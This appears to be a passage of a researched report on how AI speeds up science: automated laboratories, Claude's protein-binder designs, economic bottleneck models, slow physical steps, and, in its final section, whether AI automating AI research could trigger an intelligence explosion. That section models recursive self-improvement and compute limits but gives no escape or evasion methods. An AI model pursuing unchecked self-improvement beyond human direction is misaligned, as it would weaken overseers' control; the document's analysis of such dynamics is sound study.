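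The A-Lab's team has since given up the claim that the materials were new to science. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that "new" meant new to the prediction software. They dropped one compound that had been in the training data and reanalysed the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. The corrected total is 36 of 57 targets, or 63% instead of 71%. They defend the software's identification of most compounds, so the two groups still seem to disagree about what some of the powders were. A 2026 review, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, repeats the original figure of 41 of 58.

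The robots made dozens of materials with little help, which was impressive whether or not the materials were new. The weak point was interpreting the results. Errors there also lead to the wrong next experiment, and an automated laboratory can repeat them much faster than a person could.

### What automated laboratories can do in 2026

*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the A-Lab was running through the night at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round. Work stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. A graduate student then gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed using the laboratory's cameras. People also maintain the machines and decide what the laboratory should investigate.

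Other laboratories automate different work. One production line in Germany can make and test an estimated 216 thin-film devices, such as solar cells, in a working day. North Carolina State University's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) describes its chemists' system, which searches through hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions. *How to accelerate the inorganic materials synthesis* also covers systems that run reactions in tiny channels of liquid, and others in which people do some steps by hand.

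All these laboratories do many similar experiments, which also makes them affordable. Suppose an automated laboratory costs $1 million a year to own and run. If it tests 200 samples a day on 300 days a year, each test costs about $17. If researchers supply only ten samples a day, each test costs about $333, and hiring a technician might be cheaper. Breakdowns are expensive too, because most of the costs continue while the robots are idle.

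Robots are much less useful when every experiment needs a different procedure. The A-Lab can't switch from baking powders to operating on mice. A biologist who notices something odd under a microscope can improvise a new test that afternoon, while a robot may need new hardware. Fieldwork and patient trials are even further from automation. Robin produces only an outline of an experiment, which scientists have to turn into an exact protocol before a robot could follow it.

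### Designing proteins with a language model

Shanehsazzadeh's protein project is one of the largest laboratory tests of a language model's decisions. Claude was asked to design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many drugs work this way, and designing a binder has historically taken a specialist weeks or months. Claude received a 16,000-word guide to the process, the names of 16 targets, and money to rent computing power. It chose where on each target to attach, installed and ran specialised design models, and returned 30 ranked designs per target after 24 to 48 hours.

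People had chosen the targets and written the guide, but they made none of the design decisions. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the proteins exactly as Claude had designed them. One target clumped together and gave no usable data. Claude found binders for 14 of the other 15, and 354 of its 1,320 designs bound.

When each model worked on a large batch of targets at once, 22.6% of Claude Opus 4.8's designs and 26.7% of Claude Mythos Preview's bound to their targets. Mythos Preview's share rose to 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time, with 2.8 times as much computing per target. Anthropic puts the usual figure at 10% to 15%, but this comes from a database covering different targets and teams.

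Six of the targets had featured in open design competitions, and one of the same laboratories had tested the entries. Claude's designs bound more often than the entries for four of these targets and about equally often for the other two. For the protein RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 entries. However, Claude's reading list included results from four of the competitions, which gave it an advantage over their entrants. Shanehsazzadeh did not run a matching campaign with human experts and doesn't claim that Claude beats them.

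The computing budget was $10,000 for a single target or $50,000 for a batch of 14. If Claude spent all of it, each binder cost roughly $500 to $1,000 in computing, with the language model and laboratory tests costing extra. At that price, a laboratory that knows its disease well but has no protein designers could try its own design campaign.

The failures were hard to predict. None of Claude's 90 designs for maltose-binding protein bound to it, although their computer scores were almost as high as those of designs for much easier targets. Even the designs that bound their targets are far from being drugs. The laboratories measured only whether the proteins attached, so nobody yet knows whether the successful ones have a useful effect or attach in the way Claude intended.

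### Why laboratory science is slower than mathematics

In mathematics, AI often learns immediately whether an answer works. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) says that AI in biomedicine has to learn from feedback that is sparse, delayed and noisy.

Feedback is sparse because each test costs money and may reveal little. Ninety failed designs for maltose-binding protein, for example, show that something was wrong but not what to change. Slow feedback also limits how often a system can learn from its mistakes. If each attempt builds on the one before, a system can make more than half a million attempts a year when a check takes one minute, but only 13 when it takes four weeks.

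Noise means a test can give the wrong result. The two laboratories that tested Claude's proteins disagreed about 11% of the designs that both measured. Such errors matter most when few candidates work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 drugs work, and a test detects 90% of those but also gives a positive result for 5% of the rest. It finds 9 real successes and about 50 false ones, so only 15% of the positives are real. Repeating the test on the positives raises that to 77%, if the errors are independent, but takes another round in the laboratory. Even a correct result may be only partly informative, since a drug that works in a dish can fail in a patient.

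*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) also finds that AI discovery has advanced fastest where results can be checked easily and automatically. But it treats slow checking as an easier problem than judging a new concept whose value will become clear only years later, because when checking is slow, everyone at least agrees what success would look like. The harder problem can arise in mathematics too.

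### Can the cycle get shorter?

Laboratory research can get faster, and protein design already needs far fewer tests than it once did. Early campaigns tested 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find a binder, while recent methods need only tens or hundreds because computer models reject most of the bad designs first. Of the designs Claude ranked first for a target, 49% bound, compared with 28% of all designs on the same lists. Simulation still can't replace the final test, as maltose-binding protein showed.

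Better experimental design can save more. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely explanations for a result, and each experiment can rule out only one. Finding the right one would take about 500 experiments on average. If each experiment could instead rule out half of the remaining explanations, ten would be enough. Real experiments rarely divide the explanations so evenly, but choosing the ones that best distinguish between them reduces the number needed. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) combines this kind of statistical planning with a language model, so that researchers can work out a mechanism from less data.

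Robots help most when the delay comes from people, for example when samples wait overnight for someone to move them. They can't speed up biological processes such as cell growth. In Robin's experiments, once the cells had covered the dish, they had to grow for another week before anyone could add a drug, and the test then took about four hours. A robot could have run many more dishes at once, but the first result would have arrived at about the same time.

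The gains are largest when every slow step improves. If designing a protein takes four weeks and testing it takes another four, cutting the design time to two days shortens the cycle from 56 days to 30, making it 1.9 times as fast. If robots also cut testing to a week, the cycle takes 9 days, making it 6.2 times as fast as the original. Adaptyv Bio, one of the laboratories that tested Claude's proteins, wants to connect language models, specialised design models and automated laboratories in a loop, so that each round of results improves the next designs. Claude's campaigns stopped after one round, so they don't show how much it would have learned from its failures.

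Simulations also depend on past experiments. Jennifer Listgarten, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that the experiments behind AlphaFold had cost about $20 billion, and that few fields have a comparable body of experiments. She expects scientists will have to "get back to the bench and do more experiments". Automated laboratories could produce some of that data far more cheaply, if someone checks what the robots have made.

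## What holds research back when thinking becomes cheap?

If AI makes analysis, coding and writing almost free, the pace of research depends on the remaining work, such as growing cells, treating patients and building telescopes. The economist Benjamin Jones has worked out how much this work limits the gains. He also co-led a study at Anthropic, published in November 2026, that estimates the limits for individual fields.

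### The returns to intelligence

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed talking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns this into a model based on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks act as bottlenecks.

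The strength of the bottlenecks depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. (This is not the σ used for uncertainty in choosing experiments.) At σ = 0, research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, so ten times as much data analysis is useless without ten times as many experiments. Between 0 and 1, extra analysis helps a bit, perhaps by getting more out of each experiment, but every task is still essential. Above 1, a laboratory could in principle replace all its experiments with more thinking.

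### What happens when some tasks become free?

Take a laboratory that spends a share s of its budget on tasks AI can do, and the rest on tasks it can't. Call the amounts of work x and y. Output is

R = (a x^θ + (1 − a) y^θ)^(1/θ), with θ = (σ − 1)/σ

where a sets the importance of each kind of work. If the laboratory divides its budget as well as it can, the x term makes up a share s of the sum in brackets and the y term makes up 1 − s.

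Now suppose AI does unlimited amounts of x at no cost. Since θ is negative when σ is below 1, x^θ shrinks to zero as x grows. The sum falls to 1 − s times its old value, and raising this to the power 1/θ gives the gain in output with the other inputs held fixed:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The laboratory also no longer has to pay for x. If it moves that money to the remaining tasks, it can do 1/(1 − s) times as much of them, and output rises by the same factor again. The total gain is then

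(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

The table gives both limits for a field in which 40% of the work is physical and AI does the other 60% for nothing.

| Elasticity (σ) | Gain with other inputs fixed | Gain if the saved money pays for more physical work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.5 times |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 3.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2.5 times | 6.25 times |
| 0.7 | 8.5 times | 21 times |

When σ = 0 and the money is reallocated, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. The gains grow quickly as σ rises and have no limit at σ = 1, so a modest error in σ greatly changes the predicted gains.

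Moving the money works only if it can buy more of what is scarce. A laboratory can hire another technician within months, but astronomers can't buy extra nights on a telescope that is fully booked. They get only the smaller gain until somebody builds another telescope.

### Smarter AI or more of the work?

Benjamin Jones uses the model to compare AI that gets better at its current tasks with AI that takes over new ones. The examples below assume that σ is 0.5 and that machines of all kinds do half of research tasks and account for a third of research spending.

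| Change | Initial rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely good at everything they do now | 2.25 times |
| Machines become infinitely good at half of what they do now | 1.44 times |
| Machines take over all human tasks but get no better on average | 2.25 times |
| Machines become infinitely good and take over 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
| Machines become infinitely good and take over 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

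In this example, unlimited intelligence applied only to the tasks machines already do would about double the pace of research. A tenfold acceleration would require AI to take over at least about half of what human researchers do, however capable the AI is. If it took over 60%, machines would have to become roughly 100 times as productive as they are now, and at 80%, about ten times. Amodei has described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI researchers working at 10 to 100 times human speed. On these assumptions, even they could not speed up a field tenfold if more than half of the tasks its human researchers do had to happen outside a computer.

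The 225-fold gain assumes that all "machines" become infinitely productive, including microscopes, particle accelerators and laboratory buildings. If equipment instead takes the whole third of the budget and doesn't improve, then equipment and the 10% of human tasks that AI can't do together account for 40% of the original costs (1/3 + 0.1 × 2/3). The gain is then 6.25 times, as in the earlier table.

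All these figures describe the first effect of a sudden improvement. Benjamin Jones cites Bloom and colleagues' evidence that ideas get harder to find, which implies that the growth rate falls back later. But even a small acceleration would matter if it lasted. Technology growth of 1.8% a year for 150 years makes living standards about 15 times as high. The smallest acceleration in the table, 1.44 times, would raise that growth to 2.6% a year and make living standards about 50 times as high.

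### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The most direct evidence available comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of how a research team's output depends on its members. It found that weaker contributions hold back stronger ones in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimate for the median field was θ of about −1, or σ = 0.5. This applies only indirectly to AI, because a team with one weak member is different from a laboratory with brilliant software and too few incubators.

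Benjamin Jones also points out that Amdahl's law combines the speeds of different steps in the same way as θ = −1. But if a researcher can move the time saved on one step to the others, the law corresponds to σ = 0, as in the earlier table. Bottlenecks would then be stronger, and the limit would be 2.5 times instead of 6.25.

Benjamin Jones estimates that inverting one large matrix for a statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand, while his computer does it in a minute. Yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly as much. Commenting on his paper, Bronwyn Hall notes that computing also transformed key tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important ones. New tools can also create new tasks for people.

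This argument is good evidence against a high σ, but it doesn't show that computers achieved little. If ideas were getting harder to find meanwhile, progress might have slowed sharply without computers. Researchers also needed decades to learn which questions cheap calculation could answer, so σ may be higher over twenty years than over two.

### Anthropic's estimates for different fields

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), the full report on the Claude research sessions mentioned earlier, covers 207,049 sessions from 2 August to 30 September 2026 and a survey of 528 scientists. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a language model assigned each session to one of 7,262 research tasks in 34 fields. It assigned the right field to 83% of 5,000 artificial transcripts and the right task to 69%. The team reports that the main correlations barely change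 when only the sessions classified with high confidence are kept.

The team compared the sessions with estimates of how scientists divide their research time. The table leaves out the smaller categories.

| Kind of work | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
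| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The surveyed scientists ranked ideas and hypotheses as the most important work for discovery and gathering data second, but they use Claude least for these tasks. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), they instead use AI for what it already does well. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.78 between AI's estimated ability at a task and how well the task suits reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and getting feedback. The correlation between AI's estimated ability and the amount of physical work in a task is −0.57.

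The low figure for hypotheses partly reflects which product people used. In Claude Science, which Anthropic built for researchers, hypotheses account for about 8% of sessions, close to their share of research time. Scientists also may not need more hypotheses. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that nearly half of the researchers in Google's survey had a growing backlog of untested ones. The results of both surveys make sense if scientists want better ideas, or better ways to tell which ones are worth testing.

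#### Three scenarios

Anthropic then modelled how much research a fixed budget could produce if scientists used AI for everything it could do. In the three scenarios, AI stays at its present level, does 75% of non-physical work, or does all of it. Nobody has observed the gains that the model predicts.

| Field | Present abilities | 75% of non-physical work | All non-physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
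| Computer science | 1.96 times | nearly 8 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Statistics | 2.02 times | about 7 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 2 to 3 times | 3 to 4 times |

The last two columns of the chemistry row show the ranges for laboratory fields in general. Researchers in agriculture, biomedicine, chemistry and materials science spend 38% to 41% of their hours on hands-on work, according to 新智元, compared with about 4% in most other fields. History and art need little physical work, but their present gains are small (an estimated 1.35 times for art) because AI is worse at interpretation.

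For the first scenario, the team took a scale from the survey, running from no AI help to full automation, and matched its levels to tasks using a language model's ranking of how well AI can do them. On this basis, AI could take over 27% to 52% of research hours, depending on the field, with a median of 38%. PyTorchKR reports that the study's task database puts 63.4% of researchers' time into teaching, reviewing and other work that isn't research. That figure is rough, because a language model helped to build the database. It leaves about 16 hours of research in a 45-hour week. At the median, AI could take over about 6 of them, close to the 7 hours that scientists in Google's survey say they save.

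The 16-fold ceiling comes from the assumed cost of AI. The model assumes that an AI agent costs $30 an hour, a researcher costs $95 an hour, and the agent needs 0.2 hours to replace an hour of human work. AI therefore does $95 worth of work for $6, so in a field without physical work, a fixed budget buys about 16 times as much research. Halving the price of AI would double that to 32. The real price is uncertain, because agents may need far more computing for hard problems than for routine ones.

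If p is the share of work that stays human and c is the cost of AI relative to people, the bottleneck formula becomes

gain = (p + (1 − p) c^(1 − σ))^(−1/(1 − σ))

With p = 0.4 and c = 6/95, the gain is 3.0 times if the elasticity σ is 0.4, 3.3 times if it is 0.5 and 4.0 times if it is 0.7. Anthropic's figure of 3 to 4 times for laboratory fields therefore fits an elasticity close to the 0.5 that Ahmadpoor and Jones found. At 0.5, halving the price of AI would raise the gain only from 3.3 to 3.9 times, so cheaper AI helps a chemist much less than a statistician.

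Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that the model doesn't fully count equipment and materials, or the quality of hypotheses. If equipment and materials take a third of a laboratory's budget and people do 40% of the remaining work by hand, AI can take over work that accounts for only 40% of total costs. The gain at σ = 0.5 then drops from 3.3 times to about 2 times. Even in a field with no hands-on work, spending 10% of the budget on things AI can't replace would reduce the gain from 16 times to about 9 times.

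If all research became 3 to 4 times as productive, as Anthropic projects for laboratory fields, technology growth would initially rise from 1.25% a year to between 2.9% and 3.5%, assuming the usual exponents. In the long run, the level of technology would be 41% to 54% higher than otherwise, the same gain as from having three to four times as many equally able scientists.

### Delays that money can't shorten

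These formulas include the cost of each task but not the minimum time it takes, so they imply that a laboratory with more money can always do more. Ten research teams still can't raise a generation of mice in a tenth of the time one team needs. The table gives approximate times for some slow steps in research.

| Step | Usual time | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One generation of laboratory mice | 10 to 12 weeks | Pregnancy and growth |
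| A study of lifespan in mice | 2 to 3 years | How long mice live |
| Treatment in a large Alzheimer's drug trial | About 18 months per patient | The disease progresses slowly |
| All human trials of a new drug | 8 to 10 years | Recruiting and following patients in several stages |
| US review of a new drug | 8 to 12 months | Checking the evidence |
| The Large Hadron Collider | 14 years from approval to first beam | Design and construction |
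| The James Webb Space Telescope | About 25 years from early planning to launch | Design, construction and testing |

Suppose a drug takes five years to reach human trials, nine years to get through them and one year to get approval. If AI cut the first stage to one year, the total would fall from 15 years to 11, so the drug would reach patients about 1.4 times as fast. A company could develop many more drugs at once, but each would still take 11 years.

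This matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the last. A team that spends four months planning and analysing each experiment and three months breeding the mice for it completes about 17 rounds in a decade. If the planning and analysis were instant, it would complete 40. More money would let it run more experiments in each round, but not more rounds. This is a reason for a low λ in the idea production function, because extra research done at the same time can't build on results that don't exist yet.

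The problem is worse for large instruments. An AI system might suggest a better particle accelerator this year, but physicists may have to wait until the 2040s for its data. AI could still find more in the data from existing instruments, a gain that is possible even if other inputs stay fixed.

### Can AI get round the slow steps?

But AI can also change the experiments themselves. If AI does all the thinking for free and also halves the physical work behind each result, the gain at σ = 0.5 doubles from 6.25 to 12.5 times. Protein designers have already cut the number of designs they test by far more than half.

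AI could also make each slow experiment more likely to succeed. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If AI picked drugs well enough to raise that to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many treatments, even if no trial got shorter. This may be the most valuable thing AI could do for medicine. There is little evidence yet that AI can do this, because few drugs proposed by recent AI systems have been through large trials.

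Researchers can also shorten some biological delays. Plant breeders used to get one or two generations of wheat a year, but they can now get up to six by growing it in greenhouses under long hours of artificial light.

The covid vaccines show how much time organisation alone can save. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it that December. Faster thinking could hardly have helped, since testing and production took up nearly all of the eleven months. But eleven months was still extraordinarily fast, because companies overlapped stages that they normally do in order, and governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

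The trials also finished quickly because so many people were catching the virus. Suppose a trial has 30,000 volunteers, gives half of them a vaccine that prevents 90% of cases, and needs 150 cases to reach a conclusion. If 1% of unvaccinated people fall ill each year, there will be 165 cases a year and the trial will take 11 months. If 5% do, it will take just over two months. AI that could predict who was likely to fall ill would also shorten trials, because researchers could recruit those people.

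Another way to save time is to measure something that changes sooner than the outcome doctors care about. For example, researchers can test an HIV drug by measuring the virus in patients' blood, without waiting to see who dies. But such shortcuts can be dangerous. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because they thought this would save lives. When researchers ran a large trial, they found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate. AI may find better early signs of success, but someone still has to wait for the real outcomes at least once to check that the signs predict them.

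Rules and institutions cause some of the remaining delay. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that many parts of speeding up drug development depend more on policy and operations than on scientific ability. Regulators' review takes only about a year, so abolishing it would shorten a 15-year project by about 7%. Regulators affect the timeline more through the evidence they require companies to collect before the review. Requiring less would save years but let more harmful or useless drugs through.

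How researchers spend their working week may be easier to change. They spend 63.4% of their time on teaching, reviewing and similar work. If AI freed a quarter of that time, and universities let them spend it on research, their research hours would rise by 43%, slightly more than the gain that Anthropic models for chemistry with today's AI.

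## What happens when AI speeds up AI research itself?

AI research differs from other sciences because its product can do research. A company that builds a better AI model can use it to help develop the next one, whereas a chemist who invents a better battery doesn't get any more chemists. As AI does more of this work, each advance could make the next one come sooner. By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI had sped up research in at least one company. Whether progress could keep accelerating without more chips or more people is much less certain.

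### How better AI becomes more researchers

Better software adds research labour in two ways. A company that learns to run a model on half the computing power can run twice as many copies on the same chips. It can also train a more capable model, so that each copy does better work.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large this workforce could become. OpenAI's chips can produce about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one test, models used an average of 500,000 tokens on AI research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, although the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and OpenAI would have to stop serving its customers to use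 all its chips this way.

Older technologies have helped to improve themselves too. For example, engineers design new computer chips on computers that run on earlier chips. But people have done most of the design work, so the feedback loop has been weak. It gets stronger as machines take over more of the work.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or control robots that build more chips. The software loop is the fastest, because a company can start using a better model almost at once, while new chips often need new factories.

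### When does progress speed up by itself?

If AI does all the work of improving AI software on a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. Whether progress speeds up depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research to date doubles.

Each doubling of that total takes twice as much research as the one before. If r is 1.3, the workforce is 2^1.3 = 2.46 times as large after a doubling, so the next doubling takes 2/2.46 = 81% as long. If r is 0.7, the workforce is 1.62 times as large, and the next doubling takes 23% longer. In the table, the first doubling takes a year in both cases.

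| | r = 1.3 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling of total research | 10 months | 15 months |
| Fifth doubling | 5 months | 2.3 years |
| Tenth doubling | 2 months | 6.5 years |
| Time for all ten | 4.7 years | 30 years |
| Efficiency after all ten | 8,192 times | 128 times |

When r is 0.7, AI keeps improving, but its growth rate falls. When r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

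The idea production function gives the same condition. If research effort S grows in proportion to technology A, the equation becomes g = constant × A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up only if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. For the whole economy, r is about 0.31, far below that threshold. Software alone could therefore cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI makes years of progress within months, only if AI software responds to research much more strongly than the economy does.

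It probably does, but the estimates vary a lot. Davidson and colleagues collect figures for r of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for planning problems) and about 1.4 for training image-recognition models. For AI software as a whole they use 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration at about 50%, rising to about 75% if AI also designs chips and about 90% if robots also build them. They leave regulation and other human obstacles out of all three estimates.

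Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% ranges for two of the areas include values below 1. Using the averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, they calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation, if nothing else slowed it down.

That timing also depends on λ. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, the opposite of the duplication effect. With the usual λ of 0.75 and the same r, the tenfold speedup would take about 30 months. But the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump when millions of AI researchers start work.

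The data used to estimate r also come from years when computing power grew rapidly. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates of r too high. Counting only the number of AI researchers could make them too low, because one brilliant researcher may achieve things that any number of mediocre ones can't.

### How long does one round take?

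If r stayed at 1.3 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 5.3 years, and AI would become infinitely efficient at the end of that period. Hardly anyone expects this. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the result comes partly from treating improvement as continuous. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help to build the next one. Ord calls this delay the "generation time".

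With a fixed generation time, AI can complete only a finite number of rounds of self-improvement before any given date, so its ability can't become infinite by then, however much each round adds. But it can still grow very fast. If AI's ability grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would be about 310 times its original level after a year.

Reaching infinity would require the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ord thinks this is very unlikely. A system can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but that improves only a small part of it. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord therefore thinks growth could plausibly accelerate as AI took over from people, settle at a fast but steady rate once the generation time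 stopped falling, and level off as the possible improvements ran out.

Training time could become a limit quite early. Chan and colleagues point out that the largest training runs can take three months or more. In the r = 1.3 example, each doubling of total research takes less than three months from the eighth onwards, so much of the growth would happen before a new model could help. Companies can shorten the wait by improving a model they have already trained, or by training more efficiently, but nobody knows how much they can shorten it.

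### How much faster is AI research already?

Most of the data come from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describe how each company's staff use AI. The table gives some of the main figures, including one from Anthropic that Chan and colleagues report.

| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's share of the code added to the company's codebase, May 2026 | Over 80% |
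| Anthropic | Code added per engineer per day, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Anthropic | Researchers' median estimate of their output with AI, compared with no AI, March 2026 | 4 times |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August |
| OpenAI | Agents' working time for each day of human work, August 2026 | 3.1 days |

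These figures measure code, tasks and time, and progress could be much slower than any of them suggests. OpenAI expects it to be, because people still choose the research priorities and judge the results. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than ever before, but the company also had far more computing power. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

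METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates how much more research the rise in code represents. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and nothing else got faster, a standard economic formula implies that eight times as much code yields 8^0.5 = 2.8 times as much research. But AI often writes longer code than a person would. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI. Researchers also now build tools they would never have bothered to write by hand. After allowing for such problems, Kwa's central estimate is 2.5 times.

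AI progress would speed up by less than that, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rule from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Under this rule, if researchers get 2.5 times as much done with the same computing power, progress is 2.5^0.55 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. To double the pace, they would have to get about 3.5 times as much done.

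Other sources convert labour speedups into research speedups very differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that doubling the pace of research takes a fivefold speedup in labour. It disputes Anthropic's view that a doubling would need roughly ten times the productivity gain the company observed, which would be about 40-fold if staff really did produce four times as much. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

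Anthropic's internal evidence has sometimes been thin. In early 2026, the company concluded that its latest model couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers, but it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

METR later spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. Its November 2026 report is the best independent evidence so far, and it measures the models instead of the people building them. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes the results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained about 29 points a year on a scale that combines many tests, up from about 15 before. METR estimates that progress is now 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are.

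METR guesses that by October 2026, AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed, or about 0.7 of the 0.9 added to the old pace. On that guess, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast. This is close to the 1.7 based on Kwa's estimate, although the two methods share almost no data. But the 80% is only a guess, and the public version of the report omits the evidence that more computing power can't explain the change. Most of the tests also have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, so they are a poor guide to less tidy work.

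The estimated speedup also depends on when the faster trend is assumed to have begun. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses an earlier estimate by Anthropic, in which growth was 1.86 times as fast as before if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A speedup of 1.6 or 1.7 times doesn't show that progress can keep accelerating, because companies are also adding chips and staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI's own contribution would be enough to sustain acceleration if those inputs stopped growing.

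They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. On this scale, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling research effort also doubles efficiency, so r is 1. The loop then sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort again, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15%.

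The actual gain was probably lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did little to speed up engineers. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point has raised their productivity by about 9%. At that rate, each doubling of research effort in the earlier examples would lead to only about 0.56 of another doubling, so the loop would die down on its own.

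The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it applies to people's work rather than the whole research process, so the true gain may be well below 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models seem to add more per point than earlier ones. The 15% threshold is also uncertain, and it drops to about 11% if r is 1.4, as in the estimates Chan and colleagues use. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop probably isn't self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger.

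### What could hold it back?

Computing power for experiments is the most disputed limit. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and nearly all the rest went into experiments. Even if AI produced millions of ideas, a shortage of chips could delay testing them.

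Under Greenblatt's rule, if labour and computing used to grow at the same rate but the supply of chips now stays fixed, an r of 1.4 falls to 1.4 × 0.55 = 0.77, and progress slows. More efficient software could restore the higher figure by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. That won't help if experiments have to grow along with the models that companies want to build, because each one will then need as much computing power as before. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from much smaller ones, but nobody knows whether this will work for most new ideas.

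Some software improvements also help only when combined with more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the efficiency of the main training stage has improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, part of the usual software progress might stop too. Local opposition is already delaying new data centres, and developers cancelled at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026.

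Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Models can instead learn by trying tasks and checking the results, which works well for code and mathematics. This also suits much of AI research, where an agent can change a program and measure whether it runs faster. But these speedups can run out quickly. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a program can save no more than the time that part took. And a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

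AI companies disagree more about how soon AI will have research judgement than about how important that judgement is. AI can already do very well when given a fixed goal. In a project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, Claude agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring system, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models.

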